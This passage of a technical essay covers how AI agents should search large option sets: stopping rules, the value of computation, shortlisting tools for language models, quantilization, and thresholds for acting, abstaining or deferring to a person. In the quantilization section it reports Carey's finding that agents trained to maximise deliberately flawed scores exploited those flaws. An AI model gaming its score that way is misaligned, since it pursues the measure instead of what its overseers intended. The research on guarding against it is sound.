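|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Periods needed | 1 | 2 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
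| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, less risky and better on average. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The department can stop searching if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains in a similar example that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

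Pandora's rule assumes that the agent knows each box's reward distribution and opening cost, that the rewards are independent, and that the agent must open a box before taking it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops the last requirement, which can change both the search order and the stopping rule. This applies to the purchasing agent, since it could order from a firm it has never checked.

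Opening a box also reveals its exact value, whereas real checks have errors. An agent that takes the first option whose estimate exceeds a threshold will still overestimate it, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the length of the list. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent takes the first option with an estimate above 2. That option's estimate averages 2.64 and its true value averages 1.32, so the agent overestimates it by 1.32 on average, whether the list has a thousand options or a million. An agent that scored all 1,000 and took the one with the highest estimate would overestimate it by 2.29 on average, although its pick would also be better.

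### The value of one more computation

Most evaluation is gradual. Another simulation or a call to one of a supplier's references shifts an estimate without settling it. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each such step as an action with its own value and used these values to direct a program that plays the board game Othello. If $b$ stands for the agent's current beliefs and $b'$ for its beliefs after computation $c$, the *value of computation* is

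$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility of taking option $a$. This version counts only the benefit of choosing right after the computation, while the full version also counts the benefit and cost of any further computations. The agent should stop when no computation has a positive value.

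A computation is useful only if it could change the agent's choice. If one supplier leads by so much that no reference could change the choice, calling its references is a waste of time, however uncertain its rating is. In the running example, an agent holding an option worth 0.7 gains 0.045 on average from another check that costs 0.02, so the value of computation is 0.025. If the option is worth 0.8, the value of computation is zero, so 0.8 is the reservation value.

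Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, model a whole sequence of computations as a *metalevel decision process*. The state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent either runs another computation, at cost $c$, or stops and takes the option with the highest estimate. A policy $\pi$ that makes $N$ computations and stops in state $S_N$ has the value

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\right]$$

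where $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the estimated utility of option $i$ at that point. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mu_i\right)$$

In the running example, the best option is worth at most 1 and an unchecked one is worth 0.5 on average, so checking can add at most 0.5 on average. Each check subtracts 0.02, which gives a limit of $0.5/0.02 = 25$ checks for any number of options. The actual number is five, but the limit would still hold if the checks were noisy.

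The limit applies only to the average number of tests. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, but the agent doesn't know which. If the second option's successes and failures keep canceling out, the agent stays undecided, and if each test takes little enough time or compute, the optimal policy is to keep testing. Very long runs of tests are very rare, but no fixed number is certain to be enough. An agent with a deadline therefore needs a separate cap on its evaluation.

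The same theory applies to an agent that can defer. Suppose deferring has a known value $\lambda$. Hay and colleagues prove that, for any state of the agent's knowledge, further evaluation is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ lies in a certain interval, which contains the value of the agent's current best option unless the interval is empty. The agent should therefore defer immediately if deferring is worth much more than its current best option, and take that option immediately if deferring is worth much less. For example, suppose the agent can either defer or choose a single option whose unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each trial of that option reduces the agent's utility by 0.02. A single trial is then worthwhile if deferring is worth between 0.37 and 0.63.

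As Hay and colleagues point out, standard bandit algorithms don't resolve these questions. In a bandit problem every trial is a real action with a real reward, so the algorithms avoid options with low estimates and have no rule for stopping. But a simulated trial of an unpromising option takes no more computation than any other, and it may be the most informative. Pandora's rule doesn't apply either. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the known value of a third option determines which of two uncertain options the agent should examine first.

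### Why a larger set need not lead to the default

An optimal searcher uses the same reservation value for a hundred options as for a million. *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2025) defines choice overload as taking the default more often from some set of options than from a smaller set contained in it. The paper uses the constant reservation value to prove that an optimal searcher never does this if it has a constant cost per check and knows the distribution of values.

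If the default is worth more than the reservation value, the agent takes it from every set without searching. If the default is worth less, the agent keeps checking until it finds an option above the reservation value or has checked every option, so it ends up with the default only if nothing in the set is better. If the agent chose something else from a set, that set must contain an option better than the default. Every larger set that includes the original set also contains that option, so adding options never makes the agent switch to the default.

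*When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* considers the same problem from the seller's side. If each product's position in the range of tastes is independent of the others' and customers search sequentially, a purchase is most likely with infinitely many products. If the firm instead spaces its products to cover the range of tastes, a purchase is most likely with a finite number, because a smaller selection then makes the customer's search easier.

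De Lara and Dean show that changing any one of three assumptions can reverse their result. One assumption is that every check costs the same. Suppose instead that the first check costs 0.02, the second 0.04 and so on, the default is worth 0.5, and the other options' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent that has found nothing better than the default makes the sixth check, which costs 0.12, but not the seventh, which costs 0.14, because a check improves on the default by only 0.125 on average. If just one option beats the default, the agent always finds it among six options but has only a one in ten chance of finding it among 60. De Lara and Dean also prove that a threshold that depends only on the number of options examined can cause choice overload if and only if it falls during the search. Simon's aspiration level can therefore cause choice overload if it falls partway through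 a search.

Another assumption is that the agent decides after each check whether to continue. An agent that commits in advance to six checks examines every option in a set of six but only a tenth of a set of 60. If only one option is good, the agent is likely to miss it in the larger set.

The remaining assumption is that the agent knows how good the options generally are. Suppose it thinks that either half the firms on a supplier register are acceptable or only 2% are, with equal probability. An acceptable firm is worth 1, the default is worth 0, all other firms are worth less than 0, and each check reduces the payoff by 0.1. At first, each firm has a 26% chance of being acceptable. This estimate falls to 18% after one bad firm, 12% after two and 8% after three. The agent then stops, because the expected gain from another check is less than 0.1. If the register lists just one firm and it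 is acceptable, the agent finds it. If the register also lists 19 bad firms and the agent checks in random order, it misses the acceptable one 85% of the time. An agent that learns as it searches can therefore stop early because of bad finds, whereas in the standard model only a good find can end a search early.

Taking the default more often when there are more options therefore doesn't prove that an agent is making a mistake, since this can be optimal when costs rise or the distribution is unknown. De Lara and Dean found signs of both mechanisms in people in a laboratory experiment. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) finds that even when an agent learns as it searches, simple reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

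### When the size of the set does matter

An agent can ignore most of a large set only if good options are reasonably common. Suppose an option is worth $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Weitzman's formula then gives a reservation value of

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}$$

If $R = 1$ and $c = 0.02$, searching is worthwhile only if more than 2% of options are good. Stigler gives the example of a person selling a used car by approaching families at random. Fewer than 1% of families want to buy even a popular model in a given month, so the seller would have to make more than a hundred visits, on average, for each genuine offer.

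The number of options matters most when exactly one is right, as in a diagnosis, because each added option makes every other one less likely to be right. Finding the right one among $n$ options takes $(n+1)/2$ checks on average. With the same numbers as before, a full search is worthwhile for fewer than 99 options. With more than 99, the agent should take the default. This is consistent with de Lara and Dean's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the distribution of values stays the same as options are added, and here it changes.

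An agent that needs the single best option also has to check more options as the set grows. Even with exact checks, it must examine 950 of 1,000 options to have a 95% chance of including the best one. If any option in the top 5% will do, 59 random checks give it about a 95% chance of including one, however large the set is, because $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$.

The difference is greater when checks are noisy. The number of checks needed to tell two options apart is proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in each check and $\Delta$ is the difference between the options' values. If 1,000 options are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best two differ by about 0.001. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the agent would need about 54,000 checks of each to rank them correctly 95% of the time. For two options that differ by 0.05, it would need 22 checks of each.

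Statisticians call the number of observations that a task requires its *sample complexity*. For finding the best option with a given confidence, it is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{i \ne b} \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $b$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is the difference in value between $b$ and option $i$. The table shows how this grows for evenly spread options, and what happens if the agent accepts less than the best.

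| Goal | Checks needed, roughly | If the set is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| The single best option | Proportional to $n^2$ | 100 times as many |
| An option within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the best, without knowing how many there are | Proportional to $n/\epsilon^2$ | 10 times as many |
| An option in the top 5% | Independent of $n$ | No change |

For the valves, finding the single best firm would be a waste of time, because the runner-up is worth nearly as much.

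Stopping early gives some protection against harmful options, because an agent can only pick an option it has examined. If the register lists 100,000 firms and one is a fraud that passes every check, an agent that examines 38 firms in random order has at most a 0.04% chance of ordering from the fraud. But the agent loses this protection if it starts with the highest-rated firms and the fraud has the highest rating.

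Pandora's rule does not by itself protect an agent from disastrous options. An option's reservation value depends only on how good the option might be, so it is the same whether the bad outcomes are mediocre or disastrous. This is reasonable if inspecting the option would reveal a disaster, because the agent can then reject it. If inspection can miss a fraud, the agent has to subtract the expected loss from the option's value.

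Checking can be dangerous, for example if an agent can only test a tool by using it. Weitzman mentions in a footnote that his model can include a probability that a check causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and eliminates all rewards. In the running example, a 1% risk per check lowers the reservation value from 0.8 to 0.76, so the agent should settle for less and check fewer options. An accident that left the agent worse off than having nothing would lower the reservation value further.

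An agent has to do the most checking when it must vouch for the whole set, perhaps because another program will pick from it at random. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 option in 100,000 is harmful, it would need to check about 300,000 options at random and find none harmful.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes thought. If an agent should check whether every computation is worth doing, it should also check whether that check is worth doing, and so on without end. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the regress objection.

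The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay on the frame problem illustrates the difficulty. The frame problem is how a reasoner can tell which of an action's countless consequences matter without going through them all. In Dennett's example, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The first model pulls the battery out on a wagon without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. The second works through all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it proves that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, adding irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

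Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that planning an evaluation can be difficult even when each evaluation is easy. In their example, a robot can dig at one of three sites. One may hold gold worth 5, another silver worth 3, and the third copper worth 2. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the other two tests take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, it tests for gold next, because only gold could be better. If it doesn't find silver, it tests for copper.

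With many options, even choosing the first test is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. This remains true if each option needs only one test and is worth −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty in the proof comes from fitting tests of different lengths into a fixed budget, so it wouldn't affect a purchasing agent whose checks all take ten minutes.

In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) argues that a moderate amount of reasoning about reasoning can work better than none or than doing it perfectly, which often takes more computation than it saves. He compares three ways of training a neural network. Random changes take almost no computation but work badly, and Newton's method finds the best local step but needs a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent takes many quick, imprecise steps and often does best.

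A *myopic* rule is one way to approximate the best stopping point with little computation. The agent evaluates each computation as if it were the last it could make. For Weitzman's boxes the rule is still optimal, because the reservation value is already based on comparing stopping with opening just one more box. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general, but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

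A myopic agent can stop too early when one result wouldn't change its choice but several could. Suppose one supplier delivers on time 70% of the time, and another's rate is unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. One successful trial order would raise the estimate for the second supplier to only 67%, so a myopic agent wouldn't run a trial. Two successes would raise it to 75%, enough to justify switching. If an on-time delivery is worth 1 and each trial costs 0.005, planning to run a second trial only if the first succeeds is worth about 0.017 and costs 0.0075 on average, so the agent should start. Hay and colleagues prove that a myopic agent may stop too early but never continues when an optimal agent would stop.

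An agent can also learn when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that estimates the value of a computation from its myopic value (the expected benefit if the program acts right after it), the value of perfect information and the penalty for computing. The program learns from practice how much weight to give each. In one test, it predicted which of two outcomes would occur, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. Its results were at most 5.2% below the optimum, and on average 20% better than the myopic rule's. When the penalty was large, the best weights reduced to the myopic rule, so looking further ahead helped only when the penalty was small.

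In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained small language models in a similar way. They rewarded written reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalized its length. Llama-3.1-8B then used an average of 146 tokens of reasoning, compared with 215 under a standard method that rewarded only correct answers, and its accuracy was slightly higher (63.5% versus 61.9%). The models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. The training needs questions with known answers. It also taught the models how long to think about one question, which may not transfer to deciding how many suppliers to check.

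The most direct reply to the regress is *bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s. An agent is bounded optimal if its program gives the best average results in its environment of all the programs its hardware can run, even if some individual decisions are not optimal. That program may contain a simple stopping rule that it applies without re-evaluating it. The regress ends because the designer chooses the rule beforehand, when time is less scarce. A company could calculate the €19,400 threshold once and have its agent apply it to every valve order. However, the threshold could become wrong when the market changes, and the agent would have no way to detect this.

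## Can the agent shrink the option set instead of stopping?

A good stopping rule limits how many firms the purchasing agent checks, but if the agent checks them in random order, which ones it checks is left to chance. It could instead quickly discard most of the register and spend its 24 hours on the rest, though it might discard the firm it should have chosen.

### The chance that the right option survives

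Suppose exactly one option is right. Let $s_k$ be the probability that it survives into a shortlist of $k$ options, and $p_k$ the probability that the agent then picks it. The overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) \le s_k \, p_k$$

The task success rate can be lower than the product $s_k p_k$ because an agent may pick the right tool and still use it wrongly. If the agent picks correctly from the full set with probability $p_n$, shortlisting makes a correct pick more likely only when $s_k > p_n/p_k$.

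Suppose an assistant picks the right tool 90% of the time from a full list of 30 and 97% of the time from a list of five that includes it. If a filter that cuts the list to five keeps the right tool in 88% of cases, accuracy falls to 85%. The filter would have to keep the right tool in at least 93% of cases to be worth using.

A shortlist can miss the best option and still help if others are nearly as good. Among the 1,000 valve suppliers, true values and rating errors both have a standard deviation of €10,000. If a serious check reveals a firm's exact value, the best of the 20 top-rated firms is worth about €31,000 more than an average firm. The top-rated firm, ordered from unchecked, is worth €23,000 more than average, and the best of 144 firms checked at random is worth €26,000 more. The best firm of all makes the shortlist only a little over 60% of the time, but it is worth only €32,400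 more than average, so missing it usually costs little.

### Masks and elimination

The simplest filter is a *mask*, a rule that excludes options before the agent chooses. In a neural network that scores every action, the program replaces the scores of excluded actions with minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has 4,672 outputs for chess moves, and a mask leaves only the legal ones, usually a few dozen.

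Applying a mask takes almost no computation, but somebody has to write the rule, and the rule can exclude good options. The rules of chess don't have this problem, because an illegal move is never the right one. But a rule that requires five years of delivery records excludes every new supplier, including the good ones.

Companies also use masks to control what an agent may do. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe a platform run by their employer, Arcade, with about 8,200 tools. Before ranking the tools, the platform removes every one that an organization has not allowed. The median organization's list of allowed tools starts with 30, which limits the agent to tasks that somebody anticipated.

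An agent can also learn which options to drop. In *action elimination*, it evaluates every remaining option once per round and estimates a range for each one's value. After $t$ rounds, the range is the option's average result plus or minus $z\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. The agent drops an option when the top of its range is below the bottom of another option's range. The best option survives if every range contains the true value. For a 95% chance of this over ten rounds with normal errors, $z = 3.48$ is enough for 10 options and $z = 4.56$ for 1,000, so a hundred times as many options need ranges only about 31% wider.

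The first round takes the most time because the agent has to evaluate every option at least once. The purchasing agent can't do this with ten-minute checks. Elimination can also discard the right option if the errors are larger than the agent assumed or if an option's evaluations share the same error. An agent that permanently drops a supplier collects no more data about it, so the agent never discovers the mistake.

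### Scoring only similar options

An *embedding* represents each option as a list of numbers, so that similar options are close together. The agent's model proposes an ideal point, a search finds the $k$ nearest real options, and the agent scores only those. Someone has to compute the embeddings in advance, but the search is fast. Li, Song and colleagues report in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) that searches at Alibaba Cloud took 202 to 243 milliseconds, whether the library held hundreds of tools or around ten thousand.

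The filter drops the right option if the embedding puts it in the wrong place. A valve for oxygen and a valve for water may have almost identical descriptions, even though confusing them could start a fire. With 3,616 cloud tools, embeddings alone put the right tool among the top 15 in 83.1% of cases. Li, Song and colleagues raised this to 98.2% by adding exact word matching. They also tried a search model trained on ToolBench, a public set of tools. It was nearly perfect on ToolBench but found only 78.6% of the right tools in Alibaba's library, so the share of right tools that survive filtering in one library may not hold for another.

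When options are similar, an agent can also need less evidence without discarding any of them. Aouali's models learn about related actions together, and the bound on the total reward lost while learning grows with the square root of an *effective* number of actions. This effective number can be far smaller than the real one when a few hidden factors explain most of the differences between actions. The agent still has to compute a score for every action.

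### Deciding in stages

The purchasing agent could choose a region, then a type of firm, then a firm. With ten options at each stage, it makes 30 evaluations instead of 1,000. But if each choice is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time. The agent also has to judge a region before looking at the firms there, so it may reject a generally poor region that contains the best firm.

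In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) compared staged searches with other methods. One test used 345 requests in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with 456 functions to choose from. AnyTool, a staged method in which language models choose apps and then functions, included every necessary function in its top 16 for 30% of requests, compared with 2% to 6% for plain embedding searches. AnyTool needed a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. When it failed, it had usually found the function that the request described but stopped before finding the others that supply that function's inputs.

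### Finding tools for language models

A language model normally reads the definitions of all its tools before it starts work. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Tool search* documentation warns that models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded. Tool retrieval avoids this by searching the tool library and showing the model only a few matches. *TRACER* (2026) describes a retrieval method that updates the shortlist at every step of a task.

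| Test | Tools in library | Success with all tools shown | Success with a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Not stated | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Not stated | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| *TRACER*, GPT-5.4 | 128 | 57.2% | 61.9% |
| Partee and colleagues, Codex | 100 | 83% | 84% |
| Li, Song and colleagues, Qwen3.6-plus | 3,616 | Too many to fit | 81.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Partee and colleagues counted completed workflows, while *TRACER* and Li, Song and colleagues counted correct choices of tool. In Anthropic's tests, the newer model gained much less from the shortlist than the older one. In Partee and colleagues' tests, the shortlist reduced the total bill across two coding agents by 13.6% without significantly changing the completion rate. Their cost model estimates that showing every tool is cheaper when there are fewer than about 25 to 28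 tools.

In Alibaba's system, the right tool survived the search 98.2% of the time and the final accuracy was 81.6%, so the model picked correctly from about 83% of the shortlists that contained the right tool. Most failures therefore happened after the search. With the search model trained on ToolBench, the right tool survived less often, but the model picked correctly from 90% of the shortlists that contained it. A likely reason is that the better search also keeps the right tool in harder cases, where similar tools surround it. A designer therefore can't assume that $p_k$ will stay the same when a better filter raises $s_k$.

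Shortlists fail more often when a task needs several tools. If each needed tool makes the shortlist independently with probability $s$, all $m$ needed tools make it with probability $s^m$. With $s = 0.9$ and six tools, that is 53%. Zhang tested five search methods on 7,961 requests from ToolRet, a public benchmark. The methods put every needed tool in the top ten for 58% to 67% of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8% to 17% of those that needed four or more.

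Zhang then measured how missing functions affect an agent. The best search method on AppWorld, trained on 90 labeled requests, gave the agent a shortlist of 16 functions for each of 60 tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks where the shortlist included every function it needed, but only 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the right functions, it completed 26 of those 39, so the missing functions caused most of the failures.

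A search can miss tools because of how the agent describes the task. In Partee and colleagues' Codex sessions, the first search returned every needed tool 93% of the time. It missed 24 required calls, and they attribute only one of those misses to the ranking. Most came from how the agent had divided the task into steps before searching.

### When most of a small library survives

A high survival rate is easy to achieve by keeping nearly everything. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, argue that such a filter may do no better than random selection. They count a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant item. If $R$ of $N$ tools are relevant, a random selection of $K$ tools succeeds with probability

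$$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \binom{N-R}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

When four of 58 tools are relevant, a random selection of five includes at least one relevant tool 31% of the time. The chance rises to 83% for a selection of 20 and 94% for a selection of 29. A search that returned half the tools and always included a relevant one would therefore beat random selection by only six percentage points.

This argument works only if any one of the four tools is enough. If the task needs all four, a random half of the library contains them 5.6% of the time, so a search that always returned them would be much better than chance. If only one tool is right, a random half contains it 50% of the time. The calculation also evaluates only the filter, so it doesn't imply that a model shown all 58 tools chooses among them at random.

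Repantis and colleagues tested a language model, not an agent with tools, on sorting newsgroup posts by topic. When they gave it 100 retrieved posts instead of 10, the searches succeeded more often, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, but the result still supports keeping a shortlist as short as the survival rate allows.

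### Choosing at random from the best

None of these filters removes a fraudulent firm that outscores every honest one, and a shortlist based on scores always keeps it. Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of narrowing, called *quantilization*, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), a summary from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the method. The agent starts with a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how often a careful human buyer would choose each firm. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction $f$ of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $D$. With $f = 1$ it imitates the human, and as $f$ approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action the human might choose.

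The limit on harm follows from how much this can raise the probability of any one action. Let $Q_f(a)$ be the probability that the agent picks action $a$. For actions within the top fraction, it is $D(a)/f$, since their probabilities must now add up to 1. For all others it is zero, except that an action on the boundary may keep part of its probability. Therefore $Q_f(a) \le D(a)/f$ for every action. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ causes, then

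$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_f}[h] = \sum_a Q_f(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h]}{f}$$

The expected harm is at most $1/f$ times its level under the trusted distribution, even if every harmful action gets a top score. The number of options doesn't appear in the bound.

Suppose that $D$ gives every firm on the register the same probability, and that 1 in 100,000 is such a fraud, as in the earlier example. With $f = 0.01$, the agent orders from a fraud at most 0.1% of the time, however long the register is, compared with 9.5% if it took the top-rated of 10,000 firms. When the firm it picks is honest, that firm is worth about €18,800 more than average, compared with €27,200 if it took the top-rated one. Quantilizing is better on average if an order from a fraud leaves the company more than about €62,000 worse off than an order from an average firm.

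Instead of scoring the whole register, the agent can draw 1,000 firms at random, score those, and pick at random among the best ten, with the same limit on harm. Taking the best of 100 random firms also keeps that limit, because no firm's chance of being chosen can rise more than a hundredfold, but that firm is worth only €17,700 more than average. Taylor proved that no other method guarantees as much estimated value for the same limit on harm as picking at random among the best firms.

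### Objections to quantilization

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The distribution has to be much safer than the agent needs to be. If human buyers choose a fraudulent firm 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $f = 0.01$ could choose one up to 100% of the time. The distribution must also include good options, because a quantilizer can't choose a firm that human buyers would never consider.

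Choosing $f$ is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* warns that as $f$ gets lower, performance seems to improve but the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. And a quantilizer that builds or modifies other agents has no particular reason to make them quantilizers.

The guarantee also depends on what the agent's score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score can miss large harms but only limited benefits. If the missed harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. In that case, the human's actions may look safe on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer might select mostly the harmful actions.

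Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, agents trained to maximize the score exploited its flaws, and quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer with $f = 0.01$ did substantially better than imitation in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. Carey suggests that small samples and imperfect learning could weaken the guarantee in practice.

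Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If an agent quantilizes with $f = 0.1$ at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

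### When narrowing is not enough

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right option but harder to choose from. Narrowing fails when no affordable length gives a high enough product $s_k p_k$. Suppose an irreversible order requires a 90% chance of choosing the right firm, and the purchasing agent has these rates:

| Shortlist length | Right firm survives | Agent then picks it | Overall |
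|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| 20 | 93% | 92% | 86% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% | 74% |

If the agent has to choose, it should shortlist 20 firms, but even then it falls short of 90%. It has to abstain or defer unless it can find a better filter or a more accurate check. When several firms would be acceptable, it should compare expected values instead. Narrowing has failed if the final pick, including the risk of undetected harm, has a lower expected value than the default or deferring.

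The agent must also know these rates, and it can't learn the survival rate from the shortlist, because a list without the right firm may look as plausible as one with it. In Zhang's test, the agent took a median of 19 steps when it had the right functions and 32 with the retrieved shortlists, most of which were incomplete, so missing functions tended to prolong its work before it failed. A designer can estimate the survival rate from past cases with known answers, but the estimate may be wrong for a different kind of case. Deferring by giving a person only the shortlist doesn't solve the problem either, because they can't choose a firm that the filter has removed.

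## How should the threshold between acting, abstaining and deferring be set?

The purchasing agent's best shortlist gave it an 86% chance of choosing the right firm, just short of the 90% required for the order. Raising that requirement would send more orders to the head of purchasing, and lowering it would let more bad orders through, so the right figure depends on how the burden of extra reviews compares with the harm from extra bad orders.

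### The cost of asking and the cost of an error

The standard rule comes from research on character recognition. A machine that can't tell a smudged 3 from an 8 can reject the character, which avoids a possible error but leaves work for a clerk. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that the machine should reject whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting.

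For an agent that can ask a person, let $p$ be the chance that its preferred option is right, $L$ the cost of an error and $c_d$ the cost of asking. Suppose first that the person is always right. Acting then costs $(1-p)L$ on average and asking costs $c_d$, so the agent should act only if

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c_d}{L}$$

If a bad valve order costs €20,000 and a question costs €1,000 in working time and delay, the ratio is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. The agent doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, because Chow's rule leads to the same decision for every probability on the same side of the threshold (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

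A real head of purchasing also makes mistakes. If the person is right with probability $q$, asking costs $c_d + (1-q)L$ on average, and the agent should act if

$$p \ge q - \frac{c_d}{L}$$

With $q = 0.9$, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The agent with an 86% chance of being right should therefore place the order itself, although it should defer if the person it could ask were infallible. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same threshold for a language model that can hand a task to a stronger model. In his example, the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the cost ratio is 0.15, so the weaker model should finish the task itself if its chance of success is above 75%.

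An agent that is very unsure may still have no reason to ask. Suppose two suppliers have identical records and nobody can tell which will deliver on time. Then $p$ and $q$ are both about 0.5, and asking would waste €1,000. But if the agent is unsure only because it can't read a handwritten certificate, a person can probably help. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) likewise recommends deferring cases that are ambiguous in a way that favors the expert.

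Mistakes near the threshold do little harm. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the harm from a wrong decision about deferring grows with the gap between the two decision-makers' chances of error, adjusted for the cost of deferring. If the agent asks when its $p$ is two percentage points above the threshold, it wastes €400 on average.

### When the agent can also leave the choice unmade

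Abstaining has its own cost $c_a$, which is how much worse the default is than a correct choice. The agent should take the cheapest of the three responses, so it should act if

$$p \ge \max\left(1 - \frac{c_a}{L},\; q - \frac{c_d}{L}\right)$$

With the figures above and $q = 0.9$, deferring costs €3,000 on average. If the warehouse has a month's stock and a missed order costs €1,000, the agent should act when its confidence is above 95% and otherwise abstain. If a missed order stops production and costs €50,000, the agent should act when its confidence is above 85% and otherwise defer. Abstaining is never the best response in this second case, because it costs more than making an error.

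If $q$ and all the costs are the same in every case, the agent will use abstention or deferral but not both, because the same one always has the lower cost. It needs both only if circumstances vary, for example if the head of purchasing is unavailable at night or stock levels change. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as deferral to a single expert whose cost is constant. This works when a clerk always takes ten seconds to handle a rejected character, but less well for valves, where the cost of waiting rises every day.

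### How the number of options affects the threshold

The number of options $n$ doesn't appear in these rules, but $p$, $q$ and $c_d$ can all depend on it. The figures in the following table are invented for illustration, and an error always costs €20,000.

| Firms | Agent is right ($p$) | Person is right ($q$) | Cost of asking | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | €400 | 0.97 | Act |
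| 50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | €1,000 | 0.92 | Defer |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | €4,000 | 0.60 | Act |

With 50 firms, the agent has become less reliable, but the person can still manage the list. With 1,000, the person struggles too and needs much longer, so deferring costs €8,000 on average and acting costs €5,000. If the company told its agent to defer whenever there were more than 30 firms, it would be right to defer with 50 firms but wrong to defer with 1,000. A fixed limit on $n$ makes sense only if $p$, $q$ and the cost of asking are known to change with $n$ so that deferring is better above the limit and acting is better below it.

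The agent can also change what it hands over. Suppose it gives the person a shortlist of 20 firms that includes the right one 93% of the time. When the right firm is on the list, the person picks it 97% of the time, at a cost of €1,000. Then $q$ is about 0.90 and deferring costs about €3,000, which is less than acting costs. Abstaining would be better than deferring if the default cost less than €3,000.

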